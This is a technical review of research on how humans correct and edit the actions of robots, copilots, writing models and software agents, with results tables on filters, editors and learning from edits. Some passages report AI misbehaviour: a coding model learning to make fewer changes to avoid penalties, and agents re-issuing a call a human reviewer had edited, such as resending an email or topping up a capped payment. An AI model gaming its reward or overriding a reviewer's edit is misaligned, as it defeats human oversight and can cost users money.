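The participants studied by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to wait until progress had stalled before stepping in, whereas many models assume that people step in when the robot's current action is bad enough. The value of the robot's action, as a share of the value of the best available one, was almost the same when participants stepped in as when they didn't.

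A rule based on recent progress caught 61% of interventions in data it had not seen, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action. Only about 18% of the interventions predicted by the progress rule happened, and 11% of those predicted by the action rule. Interventions are hard to predict with either rule, but a training method that penalises only the last action before an intervention will often penalise the wrong one.

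### Turning one correction into many preferences

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 of the corrections from the block-fitting study, all from the first 90% of the robot's movement. They turned each correction into preferences in four ways.

Two of them compare the correction with the plan it replaced. One treats the whole corrected path as better than the rest of the robot's planned path. The other divides both paths into 30 matching points and treats the corrected path as better at each point.

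The other two methods use the robot's behaviour before the person intervened. One assumes that each step was worse than the one before, so an intervention at step 6 gives five preferences: step 1 over step 2, step 2 over step 3, and so on. The other assumes that the steps got better up to some unknown peak and then got worse, and it estimates the peak from the data.

A small neural network then learned to assign each moment a value consistent with the preferences. Wang and Fitzgerald tested these values on two tasks, identifying the person's goal and predicting how long until the person stepped in. Goal error in the table is a KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between the estimated and true goals and is 0 for a perfect match.

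| Source of the preferences | Goal error | Timing error (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole corrected path over the plan | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Corrected path over the plan, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Rise and decline before the correction | 0.239 | 1.11 |

The correction was a better guide than the steps before it to what people wanted, but a worse guide to when they would act. Keeping a separate value for each source did about as well as the best single method on both tasks. Performance mostly held up on participants whose corrections were not in the training data.

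Preferences between neighbouring steps also worked better than preferences between every earlier step and every later one. An intervention seems to show that things had recently been getting worse, but not how to rank everything the robot did.

The results count against the simple weighted sum that Losey and colleagues use. When Wang and Fitzgerald replaced the network with a weighted sum of the same features, goal errors rose to between 1.6 and 2.9. However, training used the true goals, and the data came from one arm and one kind of task. No robot acted on the learned values, so it is unknown whether they would reduce the number of corrections a robot needs.

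Building preferences from the correction itself also assumes that the correction was an improvement. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Actions taken during corrections implied a route to success 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for actions in human demonstrations. In 30% of the corrected stretches, the robot ended up further from success than it began.

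These figures may undervalue a person who was using a different but workable method. Even so, the assumption that an edit is better than the proposal fails fairly often, and the noise term in Tucker and colleagues' formula can be large.

### Learning from edits to text

People who use writing assistants edit the drafts because they need the finished text, so the developer can collect the edits for free. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study how best to train on these edits. Each record contains the request, the model's draft and the user's edited version.

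Suppose the draft is "Pay Ada 20" and the user changes it to "Pay Ada 12". The edited text can serve as a training target, so that the model learns to write "Pay Ada 12", or the two versions can form a preference pair, with the edit ranked above the draft. The record also gives a measure of how much editing the user had to do, where lower is better. Here one word in three changed, so the measure is about 0.33.

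The usual way to train on a preference pair is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It minimises

loss = −log σ(b × [log(π(edit)/π₀(edit)) − log(π(draft)/π₀(draft))])

Here π is the probability of a text under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, *b* is a positive constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the edited text becomes more likely relative to the draft.

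"Pay Ada" appears at the start of both texts, so its probabilities cancel, and the preference pair doesn't give the unchecked name the boost that copying would. (Words after the change don't cancel exactly, because the model reads a different amount before them.)

The size of a text edit is a poor measure of how much the mistake mattered. Changing 20 to 12 counts as the same size of edit as changing 20 to 2,000, and a long rewrite for tone counts as larger than either.

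Misra and colleagues assume that edits tend to improve the text. Under this assumption, the more strongly an ideal model favours text B over text A, the more often people change A into B than B into A. They also assume that there is at least some probability γ that a user will turn any given draft into the best response. It follows that

distance of edited texts from the ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance of drafts from the ideal

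where distance compares the probabilities of all possible texts. With γ = 0.3, a model that copies edits is only guaranteed to close 30% of the gap, much like the robot that learned from nudges with α = 0.3. More data of the same kind doesn't improve this guarantee. The guarantee for preference pairs has no such remainder, but it requires data varied enough to rank texts that nobody has edited. Learning from costs works best when the cost is easy to predict and the original model already writes good drafts some of the time.

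In the experiments, one language model wrote summaries and emails, and another simulated a user who edited them to satisfy hidden preferences such as "second person narrative" and "brief". The strong user fixed every problem, while the weak user fixed a random selection. After training on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, each system wrote 200 new drafts for the strong user. The table gives the average amount of editing per draft, so lower is better.

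| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

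How well copying worked depended heavily on how thorough the edits were, as the theory predicts. On summaries, copying helped a lot with the strong user's edits and hardly at all with the weak user's. Training on preference pairs did better than copying in three of the four settings, but worse than no training in the fourth.

Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries, but on the weak user's emails it did little better than no training. The last method keeps the three trained models and gradually shifts towards the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was never the best method, but it beat the untrained model in every setting. Its reported worst-case gap from the best method was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the added losses, a difference too small to be meaningful with only three runs per setting.

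The case for combining the signals is strong for summaries and weak for emails. Misra and colleagues used the edit cost only to choose between models, because they found training a model directly on it too difficult to implement. Their simulated users also received the whole draft every time, whereas real users may skim it.

### What a missing edit means

When a user leaves a draft unchanged, Misra and colleagues call it an empty edit. Each training method treats it differently. Training the model to copy the user's final text teaches it to write the same draft again. A preference pair contains the same text twice, so the terms in the DPO formula cancel and the model learns nothing. A method that scores drafts by how much the user edits them gives this draft a 0, the best possible score.

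Jeon and colleagues treat doing nothing as a choice like any other. Suppose the robot proposes 1.0 and the overseer leaves it alone when they could have changed it to 0.6. With the earlier numbers, the relaxed overseer would do this 23% of the time and the cautious one 1%. The robot should now be 95% sure that the overseer is relaxed.

But the lack of an edit is strong evidence only if the overseer is paying attention. If they look away half the time, the chance of no edit is 62% for the relaxed overseer and 51% for the cautious one, so the robot should be only 55% sure that the overseer is relaxed.

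The same is true of the unedited parts of an edited action. A reviewer who corrects the amount of a payment has at least opened the payment, but may not have read the recipient's name. An application could ask the reviewer to confirm each important field, which would make an unchanged field better evidence of approval but would also slow down reviewing.

Commercial systems already train on what users leave unchanged. The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its model, Composer, on users' responses to the model's work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that this training made the model's changes stay in users' code 2.28% more often, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

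The model also learned to put off risky changes by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company altered the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer changes. An agent that proposes nothing never needs correcting, so any training signal that counts the absence of corrections as success has the same weakness.

Visible approval can also mislead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined user reactions in two large collections of chat logs. The prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than a random sample, so reinforcing the responses people liked could teach a model the wrong behavior. Training on negative feedback gave mixed results.

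### When the real reason isn't among the candidates

The update after an edit compares the candidate reasons with each other, so it favors one even if all are wrong. Suppose the overseer slowed the robot because the floor was wet. A robot that considers only *w* may conclude that the overseer is cautious everywhere, and move slowly on dry floors too.

A single correction often fits several reasons. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. In one of their simulated tests, a cup stood beside the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. None of the models trained on corrections to the robot's path learned this. Instead, they learned to avoid the place where the two objects had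 been.

The proposed remedy is to keep the robot's path fixed and have the person move objects until the path is acceptable. If moving the laptop solves the problem, the arm's posture can't be the reason. From these edits, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, wherever the laptop stood. Other models that could use the edits avoided too wide an area. The researchers created all the corrections themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users would find it natural to edit the scene.

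Another safeguard is to give less weight to a correction that none of the candidate reasons explains well. Wang and colleagues credit this idea to Bobu and colleagues. It protects the robot from learning something false, but it doesn't identify the missing reason.

The overseer can also give the reason for an edit. In *OopsieRecover*, a person takes over from the robot, corrects it and explains the mistake, for example by saying that the mug should stay upright. A vision-language model uses this explanation, the steps just before the takeover and the correction to write a small program that specifies when the rule applies and how to score possible movements. The system checks each program against all the recorded corrections of the same type and revises any program that doesn't fit them.

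Real robots achieved 61.0% task progress with five to eight corrections per task, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The rules also carried over to new objects and scenes. However, the person has to explain each correction and say which corrections belong together, and most edits include neither an explanation nor a grouping.

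## Whether the smallest edit keeps the task intact

An edit can also prevent the agent from finishing its task. Projection and most safety filters are based on the assumption that a small edit won't, because an action close to the proposed one probably serves the same goal. Experiments support this assumption in some settings and contradict it in others.

It works best in shared control, when a copilot doesn't know where the person it is helping (the pilot) wants to go.

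### When only the pilot knows the goal

In the moon-landing game that Reddy and colleagues used, the pilot can see two flags marking the landing site. The copilot receives only the craft's position, speed and angle, whether its legs touch the ground, and what the pilot is pressing. It can keep the craft steady, but it can learn where to land only from the pilot's commands. If the pilot steers left, an edit that preserves "left" also preserves a clue about the goal.

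In simulation, the copilot landed successfully in 2.6% of games without a pilot, and a simulated pilot with slow reactions succeeded in 15.0% without a copilot. Together they succeeded in 28.7%.

The copilot scores each action by its action value, counting the worst action as 0, and keeps an action only if

score of the action ≥ (1 − tolerance) × score of the best action

Suppose the best action scores 10 and the tolerance is 0.6, so any action scoring at least 4 is acceptable. If the pilot's action scores 5, it runs unchanged. If it scores 2, the system replaces it with the acceptable action closest to it, even if one further away scores higher. With a tolerance of 0, only the best action is acceptable, while a tolerance of 1 gives the pilot full control.

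A second reason to stay close to the pilot's action is that people steer worse when the machine keeps ignoring their inputs. The same problem made DAgger awkward for human experts.

Twelve people then played the game with a tolerance of 0.6. Each landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with the copilot than without it. They also found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and thought it steadied the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

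Four more people flew a real quadrotor, which they had to land on a pad with its camera facing an object that only they knew about. The tolerance was 1 while the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so control switched between the person and the copilot, and the copilot never made a small edit. People turned the drone to face the object and then let the copilot land it. The result therefore supports dividing a task between pilot and copilot, which is different from keeping the copilot's action close to the pilot's.

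### Fidelity and conformity

Newer copilots often use diffusion models, which learn to generate realistic examples by removing random noise. The copilot in *To the Noise and Back* (2023) learns from expert actions. It adds some noise to the pilot's action and then removes it, which moves the action towards something an expert would do in that situation.

The amount of noise determines how much the copilot changes the pilot's action. The action runs unchanged with no noise, while at the maximum none of it remains and the copilot generates an expert action for some goal that may not be the pilot's. More noise makes the action more like an expert's but less faithful to the pilot's, so the designer has to balance the two.

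*Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (Yoneda, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated pilot trying to reach the left of two goals. Without help, the pilot reached it in two of ten attempts and ran out of time in the others. With moderate noise, the pilot reached it in the vast majority of attempts. With noise near the maximum, the movement was expert and no attempt ran out of time, but half the paths went to the goal on the right.

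How much noise is too much depends on how many goals are possible. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a diffusion copilot with noise set to 20% of the maximum. In a moon-landing game with nine possible landing sites, the copilot lowered a simulated expert's success rate from 100% to 93.3%. In a task where a robot arm touched targets that could appear anywhere within its reach, the expert's rate fell from 18.8 targets a minute to zero. An edit small enough to keep nine landing sites distinguishable can still make the position of a small target unclear.

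### Intervening only when the goal doesn't matter

McMahan and colleagues propose a copilot, called IDA, that leaves the pilot alone unless its own action would be better for every goal the pilot might have. At each step it computes

advantage = average over all possible goals of sign(value of the copilot's action − value of the pilot's action)

where the sign is +1 if the copilot's action is better for that goal and −1 if the pilot's is. The copilot's action runs only if the average is exactly 1.

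Suppose there are two landing sites and the pilot leans left, while the copilot would stay upright. Leaning is better for the left site and worse for the right one, so the average is 0 and the pilot's action runs. If the lean is steep enough to flip the craft, staying upright is better for both sites, so the average is 1 and the copilot's action runs.

Under this rule, an edit can be as large as necessary if it can't work against the pilot's goal, because the rule doesn't measure the distance between actions. In theory, a nearly perfect pilot does no worse with IDA than alone, and a very bad pilot with IDA does no worse than the ordinary copilot would. The proof covers only these two extremes.

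Eight people played the moon-landing game in three modes, with 90 games in each, and weren't told which mode was on.

| Mode | Landed at the right site | Landed elsewhere | Ran out of time | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot alone | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 85.8% |
| Copilot always on | 68.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% | 3.6% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 8.2% |

With the copilot always on, one game in seven ended with a safe landing in the wrong place. This mode would have ranked first on crashes alone. IDA eliminated the wrong landings but had more than twice as many crashes.

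IDA needs good estimates of how valuable each action is for each goal. McMahan and colleagues got theirs by training an expert in a simulator for 3 million steps, which would be hard for many real tasks. When they gave IDA only a rough guess at the possible targets in the robot-arm task, it still raised the hit rate from 1.6 to 2.9 a minute for a simulated pilot who made random errors.

Another way to protect the pilot's control is to limit the number of edits. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) gives the copilot either a fixed budget of interventions or a penalty for each one, using the number of interventions as a stand-in for the user's experience. McMahan and colleagues object that only unnecessary interventions are bad. In their simulations, an error-prone pilot landed successfully 58% of the time with the penalty and 83% with the every-goal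 rule, using the same kind of copilot network. Counting interventions also treats a slight correction the same as a complete reversal.

### How much control people feel they have

A copilot can improve the result while making people feel less responsible for it. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) cites research in which a low level of assistance supported people's sense of agency, while a high level reduced it even when it helped them reach their goals.

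The moon-landing study fits this pattern. Participants rated their influence over the craft about as highly with IDA as when flying alone, and lower with the always-on copilot. They also found IDA the easiest mode to use.

In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people operated a two-armed robot remotely while its guidance adapted to their emotional state. The guidance didn't reduce their sense of agency, but they were slightly less satisfied than a comparison group.

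The other study, *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), concerns a robot arm meant for people with motor impairments. A large vision-language-action model carries out spoken instructions, and the person uses a joystick to help at difficult moments, mostly when the gripper is about to grasp or release something. Seventeen people without impairments used the arm to tidy a table in five subtasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup.

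The model working from spoken instructions alone completed 13.7% of the subtasks. People completed 96.3% with only the joystick and 91.3% with Assistron. Assistron took 325 seconds, compared with 306 for the joystick alone, but people had to speak or steer for only about 183 of the 325 seconds.

Participants found Assistron less mentally and physically tiring and were more willing to use it again. But they gave it lower scores than the joystick for trust and on an item labelled "Wanted", which Song and colleagues interpret as a loss of direct agency. People may therefore choose a system that gives them less control if it saves them enough work.

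Assistron also shows that an edit can respect both sides without being an average of the two. It treats the joystick command as evidence about which action the person wants:

P(action | command) ∝ P(command | action) × P(action)

Here P(action) is the probability that the robot's own policy produces that action. Suppose the robot could pass a cup on the left, at −1, or on the right, at +1, and the person pushes towards −0.5. If the robot proposes +1, an even blend of the two gives 0.25, which is close to the cup. The formula instead makes −1 much more likely than +1, so the robot passes on the left.

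In a test on one task, this method produced significantly shorter paths than blending or the joystick alone. It works less well when the person wants something the robot's policy would almost never do, because P(action) is then close to zero. Song and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and giving the person full control.

### When small edits lead to larger ones

A filter that makes the smallest possible edit at each step may still edit a lot in total. A permitted action can bring a robot so close to an obstacle that the filter has to make drastic changes a moment later.

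Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, measure the total as

total editing = sum over all steps of (executed action − proposed action)²

Their filter uses a neural network to estimate how much editing will still be necessary from any given situation. It can then work out whether an action wastes effort:

excess = (edit now)² + estimated editing after this step − estimated editing before it

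An excess of 0 means the step is no worse than following the best plan. The filter looks for an action with both a small edit and a small excess. It considers only actions that satisfy the safety rule, so a bad estimate can lead to wasted edits but not to a forbidden action.

In a simulated test of this, a quadrotor flew past two spherical obstacles. In one flight, the controller's first command broke no rule, so an ordinary filter left it unchanged, and the excess was 2.04. The new filter edited the command by 0.72, which lowered the estimate of later editing by 0.70, so the excess was close to 0. Compared with the ordinary filter, the new one reduced total editing over the whole flight from 218.0 to 93.6 and increased the quadrotor's smallest distance from an obstacle from 6 to 22 centimetres.

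Across 100 starting positions, the average total was 101.3 with the new filter and 200.5 with the ordinary one, and the new filter did less editing every time. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead averaged still less, 83.8, but needed about 25 milliseconds per step instead of 3.3.

The quadrotor reached its goal safely with every filter, so the smallest edits kept this task intact, but they changed the controller's behaviour about twice as much as necessary. An overseer who wants to interfere as little as possible may sometimes have to edit an action that breaks no rule.

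That would be harder with a human pilot. The network learned what a fixed controller would do next, with the obstacles always in the same places, and people are less predictable. A pilot might also resent an edit to a command that looked harmless.

### Braking and steering

The smallest edit can also stop a task altogether. Suppose a delivery robot proposes to move forward at a speed of 1.0, but a post is directly ahead. It can avoid the post by stopping, which changes its velocity by 1.0, or by moving sideways at 1.2 while it continues forward, which changes its velocity by 1.2.

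| Action | Forward speed | Sideways speed | Distance from the proposal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Hits the post |
| Brake | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Stays behind the post |
| Steer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Passes the post |

Projection selects braking because it is the smaller edit, at 1.0 compared with 1.2 for steering. One second later the robot is in the same place, so it proposes the same action and the filter makes the same edit. After ten seconds the filter has changed ten actions, the squared edits total 10, and the parcel hasn't moved. Steering would have required one edit, for a total of 1.44.

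The distance between two actions is a poor guide to the distance between their outcomes. Steering is much closer to the robot's goal than stopping is, even though stopping is close to the proposed movement. Action aliasing is the reverse problem, in which very different proposals have the same result. The size of an edit also depends on how distance is measured. The copilot built by Reddy and colleagues counts how many parts of two actions agree, so switching off the main engine is as large an edit as swapping left for right.

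Braking has the advantage of keeping the robot on its policy's intended path. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intervention-Robust VLA* that this keeps the policy in situations it was trained on, but can't get the robot past an obstacle that blocks the path. Steering gets the robot past the obstacle, but may put it in situations its policy has never encountered.

### When an edit leads somewhere unfamiliar

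Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving a real robot arm two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every trial. A safety filter made the smallest change that would keep the gripper clear of it.

The experiments used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, each trained separately on three versions of a dataset with 200 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary version, people always took the direct path. In the varied version, 150 of the demonstrations followed curved or sideways-shifted paths with no obstacle present. In the avoidance version, 150 went over or around an obstacle.

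The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the robot finished the task. The number in brackets is its average progress, from 0 to 1.

| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, with filter | Varied, with filter | Avoidance, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% (0.38) | 5% (0.13) | 65% (0.76) | 75% (0.84) |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% (0.46) | 40% (0.55) | 75% (0.84) | 75% (0.89) |
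| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% (0.73) | 5% (0.33) | 75% (0.88) | 90% (0.95) |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% (0.85) | 40% (0.70) | 70% (0.85) | 90% (0.95) |

Without the filter, the robot hit the obstacle in every trial, so its safe success rate was 0% even when it finished the task. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle. The paper's headline result, an increase in safe success from 0% to as much as 90%, compares the first column with the last, so it combines the effects of the filter and better training data.

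The second column shows what the filter achieved alone. Safe success rose only to 5% with π0.5 and 40% with GR00T N1.5. The filter also lowered the share of tasks that the robot finished at all in three of the four rows, most sharply for π0.5. (The increase in the remaining row amounts to one trial.)

The paper attributes this to a familiar weakness of behavioural cloning, in which the filter pushes the arm off the only path the policy has seen in its examples. The training results are consistent with that explanation, since varied demonstrations helped a great deal even though they contained no obstacles, and they helped more than additional demonstrations of the direct path. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 finished the sponge task safely in 50% of trials after varied training and 60% after avoidance training, compared with 5% after ordinary training.

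Better recovery may be only part of the explanation. When Huang and colleagues switched off the filter in the sponge task, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 80% of trials after varied training, 65% after avoidance training and none after ordinary training. The policies from varied and avoidance training therefore probably needed fewer or smaller edits when the filter was on. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from an improved ability to continue after an edit.

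The same filter can ruin a task for one policy and leave it intact for another, so a designer who tests a filter with one policy can't assume the result will hold for the next.

### Rescue and harm

In these experiments the filter or copilot prevents accidents. An editor can also try to make an agent better at its task, but it might spoil actions that would have worked.

The most detailed evidence comes from Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*. They froze a robot policy that had been trained on 130 simulated tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate. Using reinforcement learning, they then trained a second network, the editor, which changes the policy's proposed movements. They trained the editor on 112 of the tasks and tested it on the other 18.

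The editor has three versions. The first writes a complete new action and incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the action's distance from the proposal. The second outputs a correction to add to the proposal, with the same penalty. The third outputs a correction with a hard cap on its size instead of a penalty.

Every test came in a pair, with the same task and the same starting position. The robot tried once with the editor and once without. Each pair has one of four outcomes:

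- Rescued: the robot fails alone and succeeds with the editor.
- Kept: it succeeds both times.
- Harmed: it succeeds alone and fails with the editor.
- Still failed: it fails both times.

The success rate with the editor is rescued + kept, and without it kept + harmed. The improvement is therefore rescued − harmed.

Robots don't behave identically every time, even in simulation. To measure this variation, the researchers also ran the unedited policy twice and compared the two runs as if one had been edited.

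| Editor | Success | Rescued | Kept | Harmed | Still failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy run again) | 23.6% | 2.2% | 21.4% | 2.0% | 74.4% |
| New action, with penalty | 57.6% | 40.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 36.2% |
| Added correction, with penalty | 53.7% | 35.2% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 41.4% |
| Added correction, with cap | 50.0% | 36.8% | 13.2% | 10.2% | 39.8% |

All three editors more than doubled the success rate from 23.3% without an editor. They also did more harm than the 2.0% that a rerun alone produces by chance.

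The harm is larger than it looks, because an editor can only harm an attempt that would have succeeded without it, and fewer than a quarter would have. The capped editor turned about 44% of those successes into failures, and the other two editors about 27% and 21%. About 9% failed in the rerun.

A success rate alone doesn't show this. An editor that rescued 27% of attempts and harmed none would have the same average improvement as the capped editor, which rescued 37% and harmed 10%. But an operator could leave the first on all the time, while the second would be best kept for tasks the robot does badly.

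The results for individual tasks support that policy. On the nine tasks the robot almost never completed alone, the editors raised success by 31 to 42 percentage points and harmed at most 2% of attempts. On the five tasks it completed alone at least half the time, the two editors with a penalty raised success by 15 to 18 points, but the capped editor lowered it by 2 points. On one of the 18 tasks, putting wine on a cabinet, two of the editors lowered success from 55% to between 22% and 24%.

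The editors were active at every step. A rule like IDA's, which leaves good actions alone, is worth testing to see whether it could keep the rescues and avoid most of the harm.

For the comparison, the researchers cut the policy from its normal eight movements between observations to five, and the editors beat this unedited robot by 27 to 34 points. With the normal eight movements, the unedited robot succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, which reduces the editors' advantage to 7 to 17 points. Each editor in the table also comes from a single training run.

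### Where the task comes from

An editor trained on too few tasks can make a robot worse at new ones. After training on only two tasks, the capped editor succeeded in 93.5% of attempts at those tasks but only 1.0% of attempts at 18 new ones, where the robot alone managed 23.3%. As the number of training tasks rose from 2 to 16 to 112, the share of attempts that the editor turned from failure to success rose from 0.5% to 15.8% to 36.8%, and the share it turned from success to failure fell from 22.8% to 16.5% to 10.2%.

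A separate test with a simulated two-armed robot had a similar result. An editor trained on four tasks raised success on them from 74.6% to 84.1%. On 12 other tasks, it lowered success from 71.0% to 25.2% and harmed half of all attempts. An editor's good performance on its training tasks is evidently weak evidence that it will leave other tasks intact.

The editors trained on 112 tasks hardly used the robot's instructions. Giving an editor the wrong instruction changed its success rate by at most 1.7 points, whereas freezing its camera image at the start of the attempt lowered success by 11 to 16 points. The robot's own policy still received the instruction, so the proposed action presumably already reflected the goal, and the editor mostly adjusted how the robot carried it out. Similarly, in the moon-landing game, the pilot supplied the destination and the copilot kept the craft steady.

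Much of what the capped editor had learned was apparently a constant adjustment to the robot's movements, which it applied whether or not the robot needed it. When the researchers replaced its corrections with one fixed pattern, its average correction on the training tasks, success fell by only 3.2 points, which could be chance. The same replacement lowered success by 12.0 and 18.1 points for the other two editors.

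### Halving the correction

*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* also tests edit size directly. The researchers applied only part of each correction from the finished editors, blending the editor's action with the proposed action. The table gives success and harm for each editor in new tests, where the robot alone succeeded 23.9% of the time.

| Share of the correction | New action, with penalty: success / harm | Added correction, with penalty: success / harm | Added correction, with cap: success / harm |
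| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 57.1% / 7.1% | 53.8% / 5.3% | 49.3% / 11.5% |
| 75% | 60.4% / 5.6% | 56.8% / 4.2% | 56.8% / 7.6% |
| 50% | 61.5% / 4.2% | 57.2% / 3.7% | 58.3% / 5.6% |
| 25% | 51.9% / 4.3% | 51.6% / 3.8% | 56.3% / 5.4% |

Half-size corrections were best for all three editors. They reduced harm by between a third and a half. Rescue, calculated as the improvement plus the harm, rose from about 40% to 42% for the first editor, 35% to 37% for the second and 37% to 40% for the third.

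Reducing the corrections further, to a quarter, hardly changed the harm, but the rescue rate fell for every editor, to about 32% for the first. Edits that small were often too weak to fix the robot's mistake.

Making an edit smaller by removing one part of it can worsen the outcome. In another test of the capped editor, the researchers removed its corrections to the gripper and kept the rest. Success fell from 48.2% to 39.9% and harm rose from 9.2% to 11.4%, presumably because the arm's corrected movement depended on the gripper's corrected timing.

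Halving also can't fix an editor that is wrong for the task. With the two-armed robot, halving lowered harm on unfamiliar tasks from 48.3% to 40.5%, but the robot still did much better without the editor.

### How large an edit should be

These results don't support making every edit as small as possible. They suggest that an edit should be large enough to change the outcome, which a quarter-size correction often wasn't, but small enough that the agent can continue from where the edit leaves it. How small that is depends on the agent's training. The results also suggest measuring an edit's size over the whole task, because one sidestep changes the task less than ten seconds of braking does.

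Designers therefore have to find the right size of edit by testing. They can run the same starting situations at several edit strengths, count rescues and harms separately at each, and repeat the runs without an edit to measure how much outcomes vary by chance. If the agent already does the task well, an edit can harm more runs than it can rescue, so a weaker edit or none is likely to be best.

A filter can make larger edits without disrupting the task if it has information about the goal. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for a humanoid robot that a person controls through a virtual-reality headset. The robot has to operate one electrical switch without touching the identical switch beside it. A filter that kept the robot's tool away from every switch would also prevent it from operating the right one. In their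 system, the operator names the target, and the filter keeps the tool at least 5 centimetres from everything else while changing the operator's commands as little as possible.

In a simulated version with push-buttons, the operator completed the task safely in all nine attempts with the filter and in five of nine without it. On the real robot, the operator succeeded in 10 of 12 rounds and never moved the wrong switch, but that test had no comparison without the filter. When the tool reached the 5-centimetre limit, the real robot sometimes took over by withdrawing its arm completely.

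In *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (2026), Ho, MacLachlan and Riviere found a similar benefit with a handheld instrument for very fine work such as microsurgery. Its tip moves by itself to compensate for hand tremor. They report that keeping the tip out of forbidden areas made the instrument three times less accurate at an artificial medical task. When the same program also guided the tip along the intended path, the lost accuracy returned, and safety violations were more than a hundred times rarer than with earlier methods. The tip can move only a short distance, so it can't always do both. When it can't, the guidance gradually fades and the safety limits stay in force.

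## Edits to the tool calls of software agents

A software agent chooses each step by reading a record of the work so far, which contains the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results. An edit to a tool call can make that record disagree with what happened, and the agent then plans from false information. This risk differs from the one in the robot experiments, where an edit could spoil a task by moving the arm somewhere unfamiliar.

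Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Ada 20, and a reviewer again cuts the amount to 12 without changing the recipient. The application runs the transfer with the new arguments and adds the result to the record. LangChain requires the edited arguments to fit the tool's specification and drops any not defined there. Developers can also forbid edits to particular tools. In LangChain's example, reviewers may edit a command that writes a file but can only approve or reject a database command.

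The application also has to decide what the record should contain, since the agent wrote 20 and the tool received 12. There are three common versions:

| Version of the record | Call in the record | What follows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal kept, with a note | 20 to Ada | A note that 12 to Ada ran instead, then the result |
| Proposal kept, without a note | 20 to Ada | The result |
| Proposal overwritten | 12 to Ada | The result |

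### The payment with and without a note

First suppose that the application adds a note. LangChain's default note says that a reviewer intentionally replaced the call and that the recorded call is not the one that ran. It lists the arguments that were used and includes the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." The agent can then tell the user that it has paid Ada 12 and that 8 is outstanding.

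However, the default note doesn't include the reviewer's reason. Without it, the agent might send the missing 8 as a second transfer, which is not its original call. That would break the limit if the reviewer was enforcing a maximum of 12, or overpay Ada if the invoice was for 12. A short reason, like "Capped to policy" in TanStack's example, makes either mistake less likely.

Without a note, if the tool's result is just "Transfer complete", the agent will probably tell the user that it has paid Ada 20. If the result is "Sent 12 to Ada", it conflicts with the call in the record, and the agent may treat the difference as a malfunction. It might then send the missing 8, or send the whole 20 again and leave Ada with 32.

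If the proposal is overwritten, the record shows the actual payment but makes the agent appear to have misread the request. The user asked for 20 and the agent seems to have chosen 12, so paying more looks like the obvious correction.

A developer can switch off LangChain's note with one setting, and the JavaScript version adds it only in a non-default mode that reviews each call separately.

### Why an agent may repeat the original call

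LangChain advises reviewers to edit conservatively. It warns that a significant change may lead the model to reconsider its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected.

In the bug report *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, LangChain user lesong36 describes asking an agent built on GPT-5 nano to send an email with the subject "Test" and the body "Hello". At the review step, the user changed the subject to "this is a test" and the body to "don't reply". The edited email went out, and the record showed the new text as the agent's own. The agent then proposed sending the original email as well. The user had attached a message asking it to drop the original call, but the message doesn't appear in the printed record. Another user, hopegood, filed a separate bug report about the same behaviour.

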